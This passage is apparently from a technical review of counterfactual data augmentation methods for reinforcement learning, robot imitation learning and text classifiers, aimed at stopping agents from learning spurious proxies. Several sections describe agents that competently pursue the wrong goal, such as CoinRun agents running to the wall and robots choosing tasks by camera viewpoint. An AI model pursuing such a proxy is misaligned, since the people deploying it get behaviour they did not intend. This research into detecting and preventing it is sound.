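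ACCEL's edits are closer to counterfactuals because they start from an existing level. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied 12 random changes at a time, and the algorithm had no rule for keeping the original and edited levels together. Neither they nor Langosco and colleagues compared edited pairs with an equal number of unrelated random levels. Their experiments are good evidence for separating the goal from the proxy during training, but they don't show whether pairing adds anything.

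### Training on states off the best route

An agent can also encounter new combinations of features in an unchanged level by visiting places it doesn't need to. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid where the goal is always in the centre. In each of the four training levels, the background is a different colour and the agent starts at a different end of the cross. On the best routes, the colour predicts the correct move perfectly. But if the agent trains from all four ends in every level, each colour appears with all four correct moves, so it no longer predicts which move is correct.

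An agent with ordinary training learned the four levels perfectly but did not generalize to a white background. An agent trained from many different positions did generalize, and nobody had to identify the background colour as a problem or edit it.

This kind of training can make an agent's estimates of future reward less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues added a small number of random moves to an agent's training experience in a game with four connected rooms. The agent performed slightly better in new levels, but its estimates became less accurate. Such an agent learns the value of a move from the immediate reward plus its own estimate of later reward, which is often poor in places it rarely visits. A new case can therefore give the agent a wrong training target even if the simulator's reward is correct, much as an edited review can have the wrong label. In fitting wrong targets, the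 agent may also learn new spurious correlations.

Their remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to solve the level from wherever it ends up, and learns only from that attempt. It therefore trains from more varied positions, and its estimates are more accurate because it still follows its own policy from there. In the four-room game, Explore-Go generalized better than a method that explored more of the possible states but had larger errors in its estimates. It also improved generalization in a three-dimensional maze where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between wider coverage and accurate estimates.

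The experiments measured success in new levels, not whether failing agents were pursuing a proxy, so the results are only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization. Explore-Go changes where the agent starts but not where the reward is. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin would still be next to the wall wherever the agent started, so an agent could learn to run to the wall instead of the coin.

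## Recombining recorded experience

Designers can change the training levels only if they control the environment. Some have only a log of what an agent or a human operator did, and cannot move the objects and try again. The log is a list of *transitions*, each recording the state of the world at one moment, the action, the reward and the state a moment later. Several methods make new transitions by swapping parts of old ones. Most of them aim to help agents learn from less data, so their successes are not necessarily evidence about which goals agents learn.

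### Swapping billiard balls

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, the method on which most of the others build. CoDA relies on the fact that objects influence each other only occasionally. On a billiard table, any ball can hit any other, so a causal graph that holds at all times needs an arrow from every ball to every other ball, even though few balls are colliding at most moments. A *local causal model* covers only a limited set of states and actions, and keeps an arrow only if one variable can directly influence the other within that set. For balls that are far apart, the only arrows between states run from each ball's present state to its own next state.

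CoDA starts with two recorded transitions and works as follows:

1. Split each state into objects. The method assumes that the record already lists them separately, for example as positions and velocities.
2. Infer which objects and actions influence which objects at that moment. The result is a table of ones and zeros called a *mask*.
3. Group together everything that the mask connects. Groups with no connection between them are independent.
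4. Choose a group that is independent in both transitions, and copy its "before" and "after" states from the second transition into the first, along with any action that belongs to it.
5. Compute the mask again for the new combination, and discard the combination if the group is no longer independent.
6. Work out the reward for the new combination.

For example, suppose two balls roll along a line 200 cm long. The agent can push the white ball, and the reward is 1 if both balls end the step below the 100 cm mark.

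| Transition | White ball | Red ball | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, A | 20 → 30 | 150 → 145 | 0 |
| Recorded, B | 160 → 165 | 90 → 90 | 0 |
| Recorded, C | 120 → 125 | 27 → 27 | 0 |
| White from A, red from B | 20 → 30 | 90 → 90 | 1 |
| White from A, red from C | 20 → 30 | 27 → 27 | Discarded |

Combining A and B gives a valid transition that earns a reward, although neither recorded transition did, so copying the old reward of 0 would have been a mistake. Combining A and C doesn't give a valid transition, because the white ball would have hit the red one on its way.

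If *n* transitions each contain the same *m* independent groups, there are n^m ways to combine the groups. For example, 100 transitions with two independent balls give 100² = 10,000 combinations, 9,900 of them new, minus any that fail the check. In an example from Pitis and colleagues, 80% of 2,000 transitions with four objects involve no collision, which allows up to 1,600⁴ combinations, or about 6.5 trillion. But these contain no more information about how any single object moves than the original 1,600 transitions.

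A swap is valid only if the two transitions have the same mask and their objects follow the same rules. CoDA assumes the second condition without checking it. Pitis and colleagues imagine two rooms, one of them icy. The ground never changes within either room, so it does not appear to influence how things move, but a movement recorded on ice would be wrong in the other room.

### Learning more from the same log

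In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues trained agents to play Pong from a log alone, treating the two paddles and the ball as the objects. With 25,000 recorded transitions, adding an equal number of recombined ones raised the success rate from 13% to 44%. With 250,000, adding three recombined transitions for each recorded one raised it from 78% to 88%. The benefit was roughly the same as doubling the log. Models trained on the same log supplied both the mask and the rewards.

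CoDA also roughly halved the experience that a simulated robot arm needed to learn to push objects. For this task the researchers supplied the mask themselves, treating objects more than 10 cm apart as independent. In a third environment, where the agent had to move bouncing shapes to their targets, CoDA worked better with the simulator's true mask than with a learned one.

These are gains in data efficiency. The agents faced the same tasks in testing as in training, and no test distinguished pursuing the intended goal from pursuing a proxy. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023), a thesis by one of CoDA's inventors, also presents the method as a remedy for logs that cover too few situations. The thesis addresses spurious features in a separate chapter, with a different method.

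### Choosing the combinations

CoDA can swap only groups that are completely separate, and it combines them at random. *MOCODA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removes both restrictions. It trains a model to predict each object's next state using only the things that influence it, which the designer specifies in a mask. The model can then predict outcomes for new combinations of objects, even when some objects share influences. The designer also chooses how often each combination appears in the new data.

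Learning the parts separately can take far less data. The number of samples needed to model the whole state grows with |S|²|A|, where |S| is the number of possible states and |A| the number of actions. If the world always splits into the same *k* independent mechanisms, the number grows with k²(|S|²|A|)^(1/k). With |S|²|A| at 10¹² and four mechanisms, this reduces the samples needed from a trillion to 16,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The reduction is smaller if the objects interact in many different patterns, since the model has to learn each pattern.

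In the main experiment, the log showed a robot sweeping one of two boxes to one side of a table and leaving the other in the middle. The test was to get both boxes to the same side, which never happened in the log. The results table gives success rates for two standard algorithms that learn from logs.

| Training data | TD3-BC | BCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 1% | 2% |
| MoCoDA, default combinations | 39% | 21% |
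| MoCoDA, box positions spread evenly | 84% | 65% |

The default setting draws objects about as often as they occur in the log, so two positions that are each rare almost never appear together. Spreading the box positions evenly fixed this, but the researchers had to know that the positions of both boxes would matter in the test. They also supplied the mask and the reward for the new task. With a model that did not use the mask, neither algorithm succeeded more than 29% of the time.

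This is better evidence of generalization than the Pong result, because the test situations were new. But it is still evidence about skill, since the experiment did not measure whether the failing robots were pursuing some other goal.

### What the robot can influence

Inferring a full mask from a log is difficult. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, instead estimate only which objects the robot's action can influence at a given moment. Their method, CAIAC, swaps the other objects. It measures the action's influence on object *j* in state *s* as

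- influence_j(s) = average over actions *a* of KL( P(next state of *j* | s, a) ‖ P(next state of *j* | s) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first distribution takes the action into account, while the second averages over the possible actions. If knowing the action doesn't help predict what happens to the object, the influence is zero. CAIAC treats objects as safe to swap when the influence on them is below a threshold. It assumes that objects rarely influence one another, which is reasonable for kitchen cupboards but not for billiard balls.

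One of the experiments comes close to a test of goal misgeneralization. The log contained 50 demonstrations of opening a microwave, all with a cabinet open, and 50 of moving a kettle, all with the cabinet closed. The researchers then asked the robot to do each task with the cabinet closed. Without augmentation, the robot could move the kettle but failed to open the microwave. With CAIAC, it did both equally well, because the swaps had put open and closed cabinets into both sets of demonstrations.

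A robot that had learned to choose its task based on the cabinet would have moved the kettle when asked to open the microwave. But Armengol Urpí and colleagues report only how often the robot completed the requested task, so it may have failed because it got stuck, not because it moved the kettle.

They also trained robots on a larger log of kitchen tasks and tested them with the other objects in random states. CAIAC raised success from 7% to 81% for the kettle and from 1% to 75% for the microwave. It helped much less with a burner (1% to 13%) and a sliding cabinet (7% to 14%), and the robots almost never succeeded with the light switch or a hinged cabinet. The researchers say this is because the log rarely or never showed these four tasks starting from the robot's initial position; swapping the objects around the robot cannot add movements that were not recorded.

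CAIAC also needed more than the log in these experiments. The demonstrations showed too few different actions to estimate influence, so the researchers recorded the robot acting at random in the simulated kitchen. They chose the threshold by checking which value gave the best task performance. A designer who could not run the robot could not collect the random data or choose the threshold this way.

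### A hidden common cause

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) address spurious correlations in *Seeing is not Believing*. In their example, a self-driving car usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic do not influence each other, but both depend on the sun and human activity, which the car does not observe. A car that relies on the correlation may fail when a special event brings heavy traffic at night.

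Their formal setting adds an unobserved confounder *c* to the usual description of a task. At each time *t*, every part *i* of the next state depends on the current state, the action and the confounder:

- s^i_{t+1} ~ P^i( · | s_t, a_t, c_t), with c_t ~ P^c

The reward depends on the state and the action, but not directly on *c*. The aim is to find the policy π with the best worst-case return when the distribution of *c* may differ from the one in training by up to σ:

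- max over π of min over P of E[return of π when c ~ P], where distance(P, P^c) ≤ σ

Many earlier robust methods allow for small disturbances of any kind. Here the disturbances are structured, because changing *c* affects brightness and traffic together.

Ding and colleagues prove that this can give a better policy than ordinary robust training does. In the proof, an agent makes one choice that determines whether it gets a reward at every later step. The first option always earns the reward in training, but if *c* changes, only the second does. If *c* may take its other value up to 75% of the time, the first option earns the reward with a probability of only 25% in the worst case, whereas choosing at random always gives 50%. Ordinary robust training still picks the first option. (The theorem covers any σ above 0.5, but the figures in the proof require at least 0.75.) The better policy hedges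 because the agent cannot see *c*, so the theorem doesn't show that the method teaches agents what the reward depends on.

In practice, nobody knows the confounder or the causal graph, so the researchers' algorithm, RSC-SAC, approximates the effect of changing *c*. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The agent acts in the ordinary training environment and stores its transitions.
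2. For a share of the stored transitions, the algorithm picks one state variable *i* at random and replaces its value with the value from another stored state *k*. It chooses the *k* that maximizes (s^i_t − s^i_k)² / Σ_{j≠i} (s^j_t − s^j_k)², meaning a state that differs greatly in that variable but little in the others.
3. A learned model predicts the next state and the reward from the altered state and the original action. The model includes a causal graph, also learned, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary arrows.
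4. The agent trains on a mixture of original and altered transitions.

Suppose a robot has to lift a cube that is always green on the left of a table and red on the right. For a green cube 2 cm left of centre, the algorithm picks colour as the variable to change. It can copy the colour from a red cube 1 cm right of centre or from another 8 cm right, which are 3 cm and 10 cm from the green cube. With green written as 0 and red as 1, the ratios are 1/3² and 1/10². The first is larger, so the algorithm uses the nearer cube. The result is a red cube on the left, which never occurs in training.

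The researchers tested RSC-SAC on four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. In the table, a score of 1 equals SAC's performance under training conditions.

| Task | In training | In the test | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | Reversed | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Car type | Trucks slow, motorcycles fast | Reversed | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Cube green on the left, red on the right | Reversed | 0.58 | 0.98 |
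| Wipe | Slant of the dirty area matches a cube's side | Reversed | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Behaviour | Other car speeds up | Other car slows down to block | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross on green | They cross on red | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | On opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Door | Handle low when the door is near, high when far | Reversed | 0.08 | 0.61 |

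RSC-SAC lost little under training conditions, where it scored between 0.92 and 1.06. It worked well when between 20% and 70% of the data were altered transitions. Altering only 1% gave no protection, and above 80% performance fell sharply in both settings. Recomputing the outcome was important, since removing the model that predicts the next state and reward lowered the score in the behaviour task from 1.02 to 0.41.

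These are large gains under the kind of shift that exposes a proxy. But Ding and colleagues report only reward, so a low score could again reflect a loss of skill instead of a wrong goal. The first four tasks are more relevant because they pair a feature that matters with one that doesn't, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun. In the other four, both features matter, and an agent could fail because it lacks practice with the new arrangement. RSC-SAC also doesn't learn from logs alone, since its agent keeps acting in the training environment.

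### When the inferred independence is wrong

A mask that misses a real influence between objects does more harm than one that connects independent objects. Missing an influence allows swaps that produce impossible transitions, which the agent then learns from, while a false connection only rules out some valid swaps. Pitis and colleagues therefore recommend rules that rarely declare objects independent by mistake, such as their generous 10 cm limit.

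CoDA's learned mask failed badly when Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on the kitchen log. CoDA succeeded only 18% of the time with the kettle and 7% with the microwave, compared with 81% and 75% for CAIAC. CoDA derives its mask from the internal weights of a network that predicts the next state. In the kitchen, these weights indicated that the action had little influence on anything, even the robot's own arm. A variant of CoDA that relied on this estimate produced physically impossible transitions.

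The researchers checked the recombined data by setting the simulator to each new starting state, replaying the actions and comparing the results. Most of CAIAC's transitions matched the simulator, but most of those from the other methods did not. Measuring only the data's variety would not have revealed this problem. When the researchers reduced each object's state to two possible values, CoDA's data covered 48% of all combinations, close to CAIAC's 52% and far above the original log's 30%.

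Other comparisons gave similar results. CoDA had worked well on an object-pushing task when it used the 10 cm rule, but with a learned mask it did worse than no augmentation in Armengol Urpí and colleagues' version of the task. Ding and colleagues tested MoCoDA with an approximate causal graph instead of a correct one, and it scored below plain SAC on five of their eight shifted tasks. RSC-SAC did poorly when Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested it on picking up cubes that had always been in a line during training. This result is weaker evidence because they had to write their own version of the algorithm and used it on a fixed log. In each of these comparisons, the researchers were testing a rival to their own method.

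*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on models that robots use to predict the effects of their actions, acknowledges that earlier systems infer sparse local graphs. But it argues that they still cannot fully represent how an intervention changes which objects interact and how strongly.

### What a swap can do about a proxy

Even with a perfect mask, a swap can break a proxy's correlation with the goal only if the record contains the proxy as a separate part and the designer can work out the new reward. Suppose a CoinRun log lists the positions of the agent, the coin and the wall. In one level, the agent touches the coin at position 40, just before the wall. A longer level has its wall at 60. Copying the second wall into the first transition produces a case where the agent gets the coin with no wall nearby, and the correct reward is still 10.

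Swapping would not work if all the levels were the same length, because the copied wall would be in the same place as the original. It can only recombine values that were already recorded. It also would not work directly on camera images, because they do not list objects separately and the designer would have to edit them as pictures.

Some proxies cannot be swapped because they are not objects. The CoinRun agents, for example, had apparently learned to move right. The designer could put the coin behind the agent, but teaching the agent to go back for it would require recorded moves to the left, and a log of agents running right may contain very few.

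Getting the reward right for the new transition may be harder still. A designer who has the game's reward function can apply it. Otherwise, the reward must come from a model trained on the log, as it did in the Pong experiment and in RSC-SAC. But the coin and the wall always coincide in this log, so the reward model could learn to predict reward from the wall, just as an agent could learn to pursue the wall. The model would then assign a reward of 0 to the transition with the copied wall, and the augmentation would teach the agent that a coin away from the wall is worthless. Penalizing unnecessary arrows doesn't prevent this, since a graph in which only the wall influences the reward is as simple as one in which only the coin does.

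*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why this choice matters. Its method learns a causal graph of states and rewards, then swaps the state variables that have no arrow to the reward, to speed up learning. The CoinRun log alone is not enough to determine whether the coin or the wall causes the reward. If the graph correctly identified the coin, the method would swap walls, which could remove the proxy. If it identified the wall instead, the method would swap coins and keep rewarding the agent for reaching the wall.

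The most favourable case is a robot that receives its goal as an input, such as a target position for a block. Because the goal is recorded separately, the designer can replace it with another target and find the new reward just by checking whether the block is there. Pitis and colleagues count this established technique, called goal relabelling, as a special case of CoDA. If every recorded target happened to be under a lamp, relabelling could add cases with targets elsewhere, as long as the block had been to other places.

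Logs of human behaviour can also mislead an agent about what its actions achieve. A driver may have sped through a junction because a police officer was waving cars on, but the log does not show the officer. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by training agents on pessimistic estimates of what would have happened in unrecorded cases. These agents were more robust than agents trained without accounting for the hidden information, mostly in maze-like tasks. The method improves how well agents predict whether an action will reach a given goal, but it does not address which goal they pursue.

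## Editing what robots see in demonstrations

Robot demonstrations usually consist of camera images and a human operator's movements. They don't list objects whose states could be swapped, so to get counterfactual cases, a designer has to edit the images, change the instructions or record new demonstrations.

### Causal confusion

In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to act as a demonstrator did. The simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains the policy to predict what the demonstrator did from what the demonstrator saw. A cloned policy can predict the actions well from a feature that did not cause them. This is called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

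"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, so a policy can fit the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the car may not stop for a pedestrian. A policy trained with the dashboard masked has to brake in response to the pedestrian instead, and drives well. A counterfactual edit that switches the light on or off in some images, while keeping the driver's recorded action, could have a similar effect.

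De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, policies given this action predicted held-out expert actions better but scored worse when they played, so testing on more recordings of the same kind would have missed the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these settings were simplified and that the researchers had added the misleading feature themselves. But de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier simulated driving experiment in which policies that saw the car's past positions predicted actions better but had almost twice as many collisions.

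In both causal confusion and goal misgeneralization, the training data fit two policies, and training produces the one that relies on the wrong feature. But behavioural cloning learns from demonstrated actions instead of rewards, so each edited case needs a correct action, which a simulator's reward function does not supply. Causal confusion also doesn't always make an agent pursue a goal competently. A car that fails to brake has lost a skill, whereas a robot that ignores its instruction and competently does a different task fits the behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization.

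In their own remedy, De Haan and colleagues leave the data unedited and train a single network with random subsets of its inputs masked, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. To find the right set, they either ask the expert what to do in selected situations or run the candidate policies and compare their total rewards. Comparing rewards gave better results, but it requires a reward signal to choose the best policy, even though the cloning itself doesn't.

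Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied this idea to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions during training. Removing them cut the robot's success rate from 89% to 23%. Searching for the image features to ignore raised the rate to 82% without new demonstrations, though choosing the features at random already raised it to 48%.

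They also tried domain randomization, using new demonstrations in which the irrelevant cubes varied. Always including six cubes but changing their colours and positions gave only 34%. Including one to six cubes with equal probability gave 91%. The test scenes had no irrelevant cubes, so the number of cubes most needed to vary.

### A camera that gives away the task

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose VLAs in a simulator. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, which was a task from a different part of their training data.

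The researchers then produced a similar failure in a real robot arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0, a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets, on these recordings. When they paired the instruction for one task with the camera view from the other, the robot often moved the wrong bag because it had learned to choose the task by the viewpoint.

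Large robot datasets can encourage the same shortcut because they combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In the collection that Xing and colleagues analysed, only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

They measure the problem with *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let *u* be the task, *v* the viewpoint and H the entropy, which is log₂ *n* for *n* equally likely values. They divide the mutual information I(u, v) by the average of the two entropies, so that it lies between 0 and 1:

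- Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Suppose there are two sub-datasets of equal size, with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that within each one the task and the viewpoint are independent. Then

- Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within the two sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues conclude that more diversity within sub-datasets weakens the spurious correlation. Some simple cases show that this depends on what varies.

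| Each sub-dataset contains | C | Ī | What the viewpoint reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | The exact task |
| 1 task, 8 viewpoints | 6 | 0.4 | The exact task |
| 8 tasks, 1 viewpoint | 6 | 0.4 | Which 8 of the 16 tasks are possible |

The mutual information before the division is 1 bit in every row. Adding viewpoints lowers Ī only by increasing the entropy in the denominator, and a policy could still ignore the instruction. Adding tasks forces the policy to use the instruction to choose among the eight that remain.

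More varied viewpoints may still help in practice, since a network then has to recognize a wider range of images to use the shortcut. In simulated experiments with three models, Xing and colleagues found that the models relied less on the shortcut when viewpoints varied more within each sub-dataset or when the two sets of viewpoints were closer together. The models usually stopped following the shortcut before they could do the correct task, so a lower shortcut score did not by itself show that they had learned the task.

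Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on Ī for sub-datasets that share some tasks or viewpoints. The limit falls to zero when they share all of them, but the proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. As a counterexample, suppose one sub-dataset has the first of two tasks 99% of the time and the first of two viewpoints 99% of the time, and the other has the opposite proportions. Both sub-datasets contain both tasks and both viewpoints, yet the viewpoint predicts the task 98% of the time across the combined data. A few demonstrations that go against the pattern may therefore not be enough, just as a few distinguishing levels often were not enough in the mazes.

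### Separating the viewpoint from the task

Xing and colleagues tried two remedies on the real robot. One used an image-generating model to show each recorded scene from the other camera's position. This edit is label-preserving because moving the camera does not move the bag, so the recorded movements remain correct. The other was to record new demonstrations with a third object, using both cameras.

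The researchers then tested the robot on the combinations of viewpoint and instruction missing from the original data. People also watched videos of the runs and scored each one for use of the shortcut. A run scored 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with the viewpoint in the original data, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

| Training data | Success rate | Average shortcut score |
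|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Plus synthetic viewpoints | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Plus a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0.75 | 0 |

This is fairly direct evidence that the remedies changed which task the robot pursued, because the researchers scored the shortcut separately from success. With the third object, a quarter of the runs still failed, but the robot was attempting the right task. Each condition had only ten trials, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance. The experiment also lacked a control group with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original two tasks.

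The success with the third object is somewhat surprising. The new demonstrations never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. A policy could have fitted all the data by moving the third object when the instruction named it and otherwise doing whichever task it had seen from that viewpoint. The robot instead generalized to the missing combinations, perhaps because always following the instruction is a simpler rule. If half the demonstrations show the third object, the mutual information between task and viewpoint falls from 1 bit to 0.5, so some of the correlation remains. Synthetic viewpoints supply the missing combinations and can remove the correlation completely, but the generated images may contain errors.

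In another experiment, the robot learned to put a banana or a watermelon on a plate. The banana demonstrations were filmed from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon demonstrations from the right without one. The researchers' software cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted the other object in the same place. It then added the original object elsewhere in the image as a distraction. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a similar simulated experiment.

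Xing and colleagues did not report success rates for these swaps, because precise cutting and filling proved difficult, so the scores show only that the robots relied less on the shortcut. Reusing the recorded movements is also riskier with these swaps than with a change of viewpoint, since a grip that suits a banana may not suit a watermelon.

Extra variety can also create a proxy. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, on new combinations fell to zero. Each viewpoint now identified a single task, so Ī would have risen from 0.46 to 1 if each of the two original viewpoints had covered five of the ten tasks. A designer who moves the camera before recording each new task to diversify the data would create the same kind of proxy.

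### Changing the instruction instead of the image

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, leave the images alone and add new instructions with new movements to match. Suppose a recording shows a robot driving straight down a walkway. The method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model looks at an image from the recording and suggests something else the robot could have done, such as "turn right at the orange table".
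2. The model also gives a simple command for doing it, such as "turn right".
3. A second model, which has learned only simple commands, turns the command into a short movement.
4. The image, the new instruction and the new movement become a training case.

The same image now appears with several instructions, each requiring a different movement, so a policy that ignores the instruction cannot fit the data. Glossop and colleagues express this as the mutual information between action and instruction, given the image. It is zero if the image alone determines the movement, which is nearly true of Xing and colleagues' two-camera recordings. It is 1 bit if two instructions are equally common and lead to different movements.

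In tests with 27 instructions in hallways, a kitchen and a park, the added cases raised a wheeled robot's success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. They also roughly doubled a robot arm's success rate when there were several objects it could have picked up. When only the relevant object was present, the added cases made little difference, because the robot could infer the task from the image.

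Human judges rated only about 70% of the new instructions as correct. A common error was a movement that would probably have caused a collision, but the trained robot still avoided obstacles well. The method doesn't generate images of what the robot would have seen after the new movement, which limits it to short departures from the recording.

Other recent methods construct the counterfactual inside the model and add no data. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) compares the action a VLA chooses with the one it would choose without an instruction, and amplifies the difference. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, refine this idea. Let *v* be the predicted movement with the instruction and v₀ the movement without it. They compute

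- v⊥ = v − (⟨v, v₀⟩ / ‖v₀‖²)·v₀
- final movement = v + γ·v⊥

Here v⊥ is the part of the movement at right angles to what the image alone would have produced, and γ, which they set to 2, controls how much of it to add. For example, suppose the robot would move by (1, 0) towards a familiar object without an instruction, and by (0.8, 0.3) when told to fetch something to one side. Then v⊥ is (0, 0.3), and the final movement is (0.8, 0.9). (The actual method applies this to the small steps from which the model builds a movement, and also removes some visual features inside the model.)

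On a real robot arm, Zhang and colleagues' method raised average success over four tasks from 71.0% to 90.8% in familiar scenes and from 23.5% to 75.8% in changed ones, such as a scene with a checkered background. They argue that counterfactual data are hard to scale up, but on the real robot they compared their method with the unmodified model, not with one trained on such data. Their success rates also do not show whether a robot failed because it pursued the wrong goal or because it lost the skill, even in the task where the unmodified robot went from 100% success to 0% when the scene changed.

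### Keeping only some of the demonstrations

If the recordings already include some cases that go against a spurious correlation, a designer can give them more influence by removing others. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, choose which demonstrations to remove by estimating how each one affects the robot's success:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it a number of times, scoring each run +1 for success and −1 for failure.
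3. For each demonstration, estimate how much extra weight in training would have increased the probability of the actions in each run.
4. Multiply these estimates by the scores of the runs and average them.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages and train again.

A demonstration gets a low average if it mainly encouraged actions that led to failure. The estimates come from *influence functions*, which approximate the effect of changing a training example without retraining the model.

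In one experiment, a robot had to take a book from a shelf. The correct movement was to pull the book out horizontally if nothing was on top of it, and vertically if another book was. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but the horizontal one usually appeared with a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall. Filtering the demonstrations with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%, with 25 runs per test.

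CUPID identified horizontal pulls against a white background as harmful because they had influenced the failed runs. Nobody had to specify that the background was the problem. Another filtering method, which learned to distinguish successful from failed situations, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. However, CUPID needs test runs in which relying on the proxy leads to failure, and someone has to judge whether each run succeeded. All the tests used a white background, so they do not show whether the robot would also choose correctly against the other background.

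The improvement is similar in size to those from the edited or added demonstrations, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Filtering, like reweighting, cannot add missing cases, so it could not have separated the task from the viewpoint in Xing and colleagues' original recordings.

### When the shortcut is an exact solution

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a form of causal confusion that no amount of data can remove. They keep a large robot model fixed and train a small module to correct it. A human operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and the module learns to predict the difference between the two actions:

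- correction = operator's action − base model's action

If the module receives the base model's action as input, it can reproduce the second term exactly by copying that input and reversing its sign. It then still has to learn the operator's whole action. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any training set, this problem is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The small module therefore has to learn the task from a few interventions, without benefiting from the base model's skill.

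Counterfactual data do not help in this case. Suppose the base model outputs a 5 mm move to the right and the operator moves only 2 mm, so the correct label is −3. A designer could change the base model's action to 9 mm, keep the scene and the operator's action, and recalculate the label as −7. The rule "2 minus the base model's action" fits both examples, so the edited one only further trains the module to cancel the base model's action.

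The remedy is to remove the input. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the base model succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction module that saw only the size of the base model's intended movement raised success to 95%. When the module also saw the intended movement itself, success fell to 40%.

This objection does not apply to the viewpoint experiments. Guo and colleagues point out that in ordinary causal confusion the misleading input only happens to predict the label, whereas for the correction module it is part of the label's definition. The viewpoint shortcut would stay just as accurate with more recordings from the same two cameras, but one recording of the tissue bag from the other side would make it imperfect. The correction module's failure is also mainly a loss of skill, since a module that cancelled the base model and copied the operator perfectly would still produce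 the right action.

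## Rewriting labelled text and images for classifiers

Researchers have tested edited training data on classifiers for longer than on agents, partly because it is easier to relabel an edited review than to work out new movements for an agent. The early experiments, from about 2019 to 2023, mostly used language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are very small by current standards. The results are still useful because many of the experiments compared edited data with the same amount of ordinary data.

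### Paying people to reverse a label

Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 film reviews and 2,500 pairs of sentences, and paid crowd workers $0.65 for each edit that changed the correct label. The project cost just under $10,800. The researchers read every rewritten review and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

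Workers found many ways to reverse a review's verdict. Some replaced an adjective, while others put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. When two workers edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the word positions that either changed.

The table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews and their 1,700 edited versions.

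| Test reviews | Linear classifier, ordinary data | Linear classifier, half edited | BERT, ordinary data | BERT, half edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Testing on the edited film reviews favours classifiers trained on the same kind of edit, so the last three rows, which use outside sources, are better evidence. Across these three sources and five types of classifier, training on the edited data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. It slightly lowered accuracy on the original reviews, as the linear model predicts.

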